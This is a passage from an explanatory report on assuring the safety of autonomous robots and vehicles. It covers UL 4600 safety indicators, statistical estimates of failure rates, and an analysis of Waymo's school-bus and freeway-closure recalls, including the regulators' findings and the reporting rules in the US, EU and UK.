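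In a test, people moved a rover on and off a table by hand, and the violations coincided with implausible position and speed estimates. The violation counts did not yet update the safety argument automatically. That argument initially assumed that the checks would catch 99% of large errors, which a count of detected errors can't confirm. If the monitor catches 198 errors, the ground station has no record of whether it missed 2 or 200.

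### How an indicator challenges a claim

An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims until evidence such as a test or a proof can support each one. The standards organisation UL publishes UL 4600, which specifies the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address.

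UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an indicator needs a measured value, a threshold and a claim that depends on how the two compare. How smoothly a car corners is normally a measure of comfort, because no safety claim depends on it. An indicator also differs from a runtime monitor, because some breaches are visible only across a whole fleet, so a single vehicle has nothing to react to.

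Suppose 100 delivery robots each drive 20 km a day, or 14,000 km a week together. They breach SPI-031 if they log 15 or more violations in a week. If the true rate is 0.5 violations per 1,000 km, chance alone causes a breach about once in three years. If the rate rises to 2, they breach it almost every week. But if the true rate is exactly 1, which CLM-03 allows, chance causes a breach in 43% of weeks. The company therefore needs a true rate well below the threshold, or it will keep revising a claim that is correct.

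A single rare incident is weak evidence that a fleet exceeds its incident budget. If the budget is one serious incident per 100 million km, a fleet that meets it exactly still has a 10% chance of at least one incident in its first 10 million km. The chance of two or more is only 0.5%, so a second incident would be much stronger evidence.

Indicators work better for refuting claims than for confirming them. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while all its indicators stay within their limits. SPI-031 can even improve as the fleet becomes more dangerous. If the network starts to miss more people, the robots log fewer violations, because they can't measure the distance to someone they haven't detected. A second indicator, based on human review of randomly saved clips, would help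 reveal the misses.

UL 4600 accepts indicators that count harm after it has happened, such as collisions, but also requires leading indicators, which should give an earlier warning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre in which a car in the fleet brings itself to a minimal-risk condition. Ratiu and colleagues propose checking the indicators with "meta-SPIs", one of which raises an alarm if a loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

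Some researchers want a violation to change a numerical confidence in the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones (95.66%) in tests. If it then missed 10 of the next 100, adding these counts to the test results would lower the detection rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The paper's method instead raises confidence gradually while there are no violations and lowers it immediately when one occurs.

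That makes the number more useful as an alarm but less accurate as an estimate, a tradeoff Herd and Heinemann accept because they put responsiveness above exact Bayesian updating. A confidence of 0.8 from this method therefore does not mean an 80% probability that the claim is true. Their demonstration also ran in a simulator that supplied the true position of every cone, whereas a vehicle on the road has no true positions to compare its detections with.

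### Estimating failures by situation

An average can hide a dangerous weakness even when the counts are right. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a paper from August 2026, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and estimate a component's reliability separately in each. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the usual estimate of the success rate is

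(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of cases from producing an extreme result. In the paper's test images, for example, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. The formula gives 33% instead of 0%, and CUBICS assigns it a very high uncertainty.

The vehicle may not know which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to dry weather when the detector fails, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the estimates for each situation into an overall figure, weighting each by how often that situation occurs.

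The researchers first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and remained more uncertain for rare situations. They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on the validation images of BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. These are the results for people:

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
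|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

Every miss counts equally in these rates, whether the person was close and fully visible or distant and mostly hidden. So the rates don't mean that a car would miss one in three pedestrians in front of it.

The drop in fog is large, but it is based on only 22 people. By the same formula, the true rate in fog has a 95% probability of lying between about 10% and 44%. Herd and colleagues mainly see this situation as needing more data or a restriction on deployment. But even 44% is far below the overall rate, so the result already suggests a real weakness, unless the 22 people come from a few unusually difficult images.

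Combining the situations gives the same overall rate as pooling all the images, 65.3%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because CUBICS accounts for the limited evidence on rare situations. The two rates match because both describe the same images. They would differ for a fleet that worked elsewhere. If a tenth of its encounters took place in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the expected rate would fall to 61%.

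The method needs a lot of data. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test images. The method also depends on correct labels. If someone mislabeled ten successful detections from a clear day as fog at dawn, the estimate of 25% would rise to 47%.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS never discounts old data. Suppose a camera system detects 9,900 of 10,000 people, then its lens coating wears off and it detects only 900 of the next 1,000. The estimated detection rate is still 98.2%, although the current rate is 90%. CUBICS also cannot estimate the risk in a situation that nobody has defined.

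### What a distance without events can support

If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving T kilometres without one is exp(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives the rule of three: after T kilometres without an event, the rate is below 3/T at 95% confidence. Three million kilometres without a collision therefore support a rate below one per million kilometres, because a fleet with that rate or higher would have at most a 5% chance of such a record.

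The 100 delivery robots would need more than four years to drive that far. A single collision would raise the required distance to about 4.7 million kilometres. For a limit of one collision per 100 million kilometres, they would need to drive for 411 years without a collision. Herd and colleagues call demonstrating such low rates by mileage alone impractical.

The rule also holds only while conditions stay the same. If the company replaces the software every month, each version drives about 60,000 km, which supports only a rate below 50 collisions per million kilometres. The same bound applies to driving in fog if 2% of the 3 million kilometres were foggy. If the robots fail to record half of their collisions, 3 million kilometres without a recorded collision support a rate below two per million kilometres, rather than one.

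Close passes are more common than collisions, so they provide statistical evidence much sooner. But they are evidence about collisions only if the rates of the two rise and fall together. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 therefore highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators, such as close passes, with later results and recalibrating the indicators.

### Where the chain breaks

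The 2-metre rule is too vague. Under a literal reading, the robot breaks it with every delivery, because the customer has to come within reach to take the parcel. The rule also doesn't specify whether the robot is at fault when a child runs up to it after it has stopped. If the data team excludes such cases from LOG-031 without saying so, the company's claim is no longer about the objective the safety engineer wrote.

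Formal tools can reveal such gaps, but people have to close them. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes formalising 14 requirements written in English for an aircraft engine controller. The industrial partner had to clear up their ambiguities in meetings. FRET can also link a detailed requirement to a broader one, but it doesn't define what that link means. A link from REQ-031 to OBJ-03 therefore records that someone saw a connection, but doesn't prove that meeting REQ-031 is enough to meet OBJ-03.

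REQ-031 also assumes that the distance error is at most 0.15 metres, that the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², and that the person stands still, but MON-031 checks none of these assumptions. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the braking distance from full speed doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 metres. The robot could easily check its brakes by recording how quickly it slows at each stop. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) relays a recommendation to attach indicators to claims to test their underlying assumptions. For the robot, that would mean a separate braking indicator, which could reveal reduced braking before anyone comes too close.

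A software update can make a correct link wrong even if the link itself stays the same. Suppose version 4.3 has a slower detector, so the robot needs 0.8 seconds to react instead of 0.5. MON-031 still uses the old formula, so at full speed the robot can stop as close as 1.55 metres from a person. SPI-031 would probably rise and reveal the mistake. If the update instead introduces a calibration error that makes every measured distance half a metre too long, the logged distances look normal and SPI-031 stays low.

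*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence for one configuration cannot be assumed valid after a material change. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them, and to consider updating the indicators when assessing the safety impact of a software update. On the delivery robot, the release process could block version 4.3 until the owner of each record in the table confirms that the record still applies.

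After each update, engineers have to argue case by case which earlier evidence carries over. Discarding all of it would be safe but impractical, because no version would ever reach 3 million kilometres, and a change such as the slower detector makes it wrong to keep everything. A new colour for the parcel screen leaves the braking tests valid, while a retrained pedestrian detector invalidates at least the detection rates. The same applies to repairs, because a software recall such as Waymo's also replaces the version on which the earlier evidence was collected.

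## Checking behaviour in the field and whether fixes work

Suppose a delivery robot stops for a woman unloading a van, waits ten seconds and drives off while she is still 1.5 metres away. The linked records show which requirement it broke and which claim is now in doubt. The company still has to find out why the robot moved, fix the cause and check that the fix works on the street.

### From a field event to a changed requirement

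The work usually goes through eight steps:

1. Detection: the monitor logs a violation, or the woman complains.
2. Triage: the safety team judges how serious the event is and how often it could recur, and decides whether to restrict the robots in the meantime.
3. Replay: engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the software version the robot was running and check that it makes the same decision again.
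4. Cause: they look for the first module whose output was wrong. Here the robot measured the distance correctly, but its planner expected the woman to step aside.
5. Change: they correct the planner and make the requirement more specific. A robot that has stopped for a person now has to stand still until the person is at least 2.5 metres away.
6. Validation: they run the new software on the original event, on variations of it and on older test cases, in case the change broke something else.
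7. Staged release: a few robots get the new software first.
8. Measurement: the company compares how often robots move off too early before and after the change.

Replay reproduces a mistake well but can't fully validate the correction. The old robot drove off, so its later images of the street were recorded while it was moving. The corrected robot would have stood still and recorded different images, and the woman might have behaved differently too. Engineers therefore need a simulator for everything after the two versions diverge, and the result depends on how realistically the simulated woman moves.

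Regulators need much the same evidence as engineers. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about incidents in which its driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses. For each incident, it wanted to know the software version, how Waymo first learned of the event, whether any system was degraded, and what part remote workers played. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of how others would move.

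### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo explains why its cars drove on in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to describe a defect.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | First version of the affected software |
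| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds too early |
| 25 September to 14 November | 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Staged release to all affected cars |
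| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles |

The cars had long included a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It caused no known problems of this kind until the August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The hotfix stops this feature from overriding the requirement to stay stopped.

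Making way for a bus and predicting what it will do are both sensible, but the error came from how they worked together. A test of the prediction module alone might have shown an improvement. To catch the error before release, Waymo would have had to retest the whole car at stopped buses after changing the predictions. The recall report doesn't mention whether it did.

Waymo reported that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses, so sensor-health checks would have found no fault. Comparing the camera with the lidar wouldn't have helped either, since the car had already recognised that it should yield. A behavioural monitor with the rule "while the stop arm is out, a car that has stopped for the bus stays still" could have caught the error using the car's own signals.

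Waymo's field monitoring found the event of 22 September, three days before the first related citation. But the company identified it as the first case of a new problem only after the rate of such events had risen. Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the event, and the hotfix reached every car 56 days after the event.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, which led it to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The incident also happened on 22 September, but neither document establishes that it was the event Waymo's monitoring had found. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

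### Evidence from the buses' own cameras

A camera on the bus records a violation even if the car never recognised the bus. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district in Texas had such cameras installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, well before the faulty release.

By 20 November 2025, the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's lawyers listed them in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

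The letter's conclusion that the updates were not working was premature. The software was released in stages from 5 to 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old version. Checking this would require matching each recording with the software version on that car at the time. The letter is better evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early than that the updates failed.

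The recordings may also include errors that the hotfix was not meant to correct. Waymo's recall concerns cars that stop or slow down for a bus and then proceed too soon. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars hadn't stopped at all. If so, those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which is a different fault.

Bus cameras can also miss incidents, because they record only what happens around the buses that carry them. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents. This is weak evidence of good driving unless the district's buses have cameras and someone reviews the footage.

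In its letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars complied with the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to stop. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for such a decision once there is proof that its cars break a traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

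The district had a strong case for a pause. Losing robotaxis for eight hours a day would have been a real loss of service, but Waymo's engineers had found a defect serious enough for an emergency update, and it endangered children. A pause from the decision to release the update until 17 November, when the last car received it, would have lasted less than three weeks.

### Incidents after the update

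In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total was 24. A test that small couldn't have ruled out further violations. Even 100 approaches without a mistake would be evidence only that the error rate is below about 3%, and a fleet with a much lower error rate can still break the law every week.

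NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

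These preliminary findings point to a third kind of error, in which the car did what the hotfix was supposed to make it do and then a person released it. Better predictions wouldn't have prevented this. Waymo could program the car to keep waiting despite a worker's "no" when its own cameras clearly detect flashing lights, or to ask a second worker when the first one's answer conflicts with what the car detects. A needless wait at a school bus lasts only a minute, so the riskier action should require more evidence, as with the delivery drones' motors.

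The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). The agency has not published a probable cause for any of the incidents.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), based on the agency's opening document, adds that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received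 no citations since March".

Both statements can be true. The incidents could have continued through the winter, for reasons such as the remote worker's mistake, and stopped in spring after further changes. A recall query is a request for answers, so it doesn't establish that the remedy failed.

### Measuring whether a fix worked

"Most incidents came after the fix" sounds damning, but the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in broad use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. The fleet was growing as well. This example, with made-up numbers, shows how much that can matter:

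| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 8 | 32 |
| Encounters with stopped buses per week | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total encounters | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Violations | 16 | 32 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 0.5 |

Of the 48 violations, 32 came after the fix, yet the violation rate fell by three quarters. If the fix had no effect and the fall were due to chance, each violation would have a probability of 8,000/72,000, or one in nine, of occurring before the fix. On average, about 5 of the 48 would do so. The probability of 16 or more is below 1 in 10,000, so the improvement in this example is real, though incomplete, because 32 cars still broke the law after the fix.

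Illegal passes of school buses should be counted per encounter rather than per mile, because a car can commit the violation only when it meets a stopped bus. A fleet that adds night-time trips or freeway routes drives more miles without meeting more school buses, so its violations per mile fall even if the software stays the same. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no public document gives the answer. The nearest public figure comes from Waymo's safety chief, who told CBS News that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters every single week", which may include encounters with moving buses.

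School holidays can make a fix look effective even if it did nothing. Austin's count of violations rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, an increase of 5 in eight weeks. If school was in session throughout, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would predict 12, and the probability of 5 or fewer would be only 2%, which would suggest that the update worked. If holidays took up three of the eight weeks, the expected number drops to 7.5, and 5 or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the count would be weak evidence either way.

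The rate of 1.5 a week is an average from the beginning of the school year, but the faulty software was in broad use only from mid-September. If all 19 violations happened after that, the rate was about 2 a week, and the probability of 5 or fewer in five school weeks drops to 7%.

Waymo's figure has a different problem because it counts citations rather than violations. For each citation, a camera has to record the car, someone has to review the clip, the district has to report it and the police have to issue a ticket. If any of these steps lapses, citations fall while violations continue. Still, the lack of citations since March is some evidence of improvement. Waymo knew of 12 related citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026 would have brought more than 30. If the districts and police kept up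 their work and Waymo didn't simply avoid the buses, the cars' behaviour around the buses has improved a great deal, though the improvement can't be dated to the November 2025 update.

Comparing cars during a staged release avoids most of these problems. Between 5 and 17 November, cars with the old and the new software were driving at the same time, under the same school calendar and past the same bus cameras. If the company picks at random which cars in each city get the update first, a large difference in violation rates between the two groups is probably due to the software. Waymo has published no such comparison. A few days may bring too few violations to compare, but if the defect is dangerous, the company shouldn't keep the old version on the road longer just to improve the statistics.

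In December 2025, Waymo also claimed that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The Austin cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or roughly 190 per school week. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, about 0.8% of the total. They were therefore worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, which seems likely given how few of Austin's cars are Waymos. The claim may have become true since the update, but the public figures don't show it, and checking it would require newer counts for both groups.

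### Restricting operation until a fix is ready

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in April and May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that it also temporarily restricted where the cars could drive. Waymo had refused to restrict their operation in Austin.

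The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes a second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. One car had briefly driven onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company soon removed freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, removing those trips was the only remedy, and Waymo was still working on the software.

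Keeping cars off freeways works better as an interim measure than an early software update, because it stops them from entering closed freeway lanes whatever is wrong with their software. The restriction is also easy to enforce, since freeways are mapped and fixed in place. School buses stop all over a city, so a comparable restriction for them has to be based on time of day, as the Austin school district requested.

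However, a clean record during the restriction is no evidence about the new software, because the cars encounter no freeway closures while it lasts. Waymo could gather that evidence with safety drivers on board, or by having the software plan a route past closures while a person drives. For example, if the old software entered one in every 500 closed lanes it encountered, 1,500 closures without a mistake would show at 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. Given the June recall, Waymo should require more evidence than that before it resumes freeway driving, and its tests should include unusual closures, such as a police roadblock that moves with the traffic.

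The three recalls also show how quickly the number of cars can change. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, and the November 2026 recall covered 46% more. The two recalls didn't cover exactly the same kinds of vehicle, but the growth is large enough to distort any comparison of raw incident counts.

### What companies have to report

The US order on automated-driving crashes did not bring the school-bus incidents to NHTSA's attention, because it applies only when there is a crash. Other rules cast a wider net:

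| | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Standing General Order 2021-01 | A crash with the driving system in use | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | Individual crash reports, partly redacted |
| United States, recall rules | The manufacturer determines that there is a safety defect | Five working days | The recall report |
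| European Union, regulation of 2022 on fully automated vehicles | Critical events such as injury crashes, and other safety problems the manufacturer has to remedy | Without delay for critical events, one month for the others, plus a yearly report | Reports go to the authorities |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | A yearly government report on how the vehicles perform |
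| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Critical incidents, including collisions and possible safety gaps | When they occur | Reports go to the approval authority |

Crashes are reported quickly under the American system. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. But no such report is required when a car passes a school bus and misses a child by a metre. The recall rules do cover such behaviour, but only once the manufacturer has decided that it is a defect, which Waymo did ten weeks after the first known event.

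Under the European rules, a manufacturer that found the same problem would probably have had to report it within a month as something it needed to remedy. Its yearly report must also show that the vehicles perform as well on the road as they did in the assessment before their approval, which is a direct check on whether the safety claims still hold. But these reports go to authorities, and outsiders can't count on seeing them. Almost everything known about Waymo's school-bus problem comes from documents that American authorities published and from a school district that shared its count.

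The British act treats breaking traffic law as a safety matter in its own right. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government can act against the responsible company if the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver. An illegal pass would count even without a collision. How useful this is will depend on the detailed regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

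Regulation 157 already requires manufacturers to monitor incidents caused by their lane-keeping systems and to correct safety gaps after sale, but its deadline is vague. The broader UN regulation adopted in June 2026, which also introduces the new data recorders, makes on-road monitoring and reporting part of approval for automated vehicles in general. The regulation would not bind the United States, which doesn't belong to the agreement behind these approvals and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.
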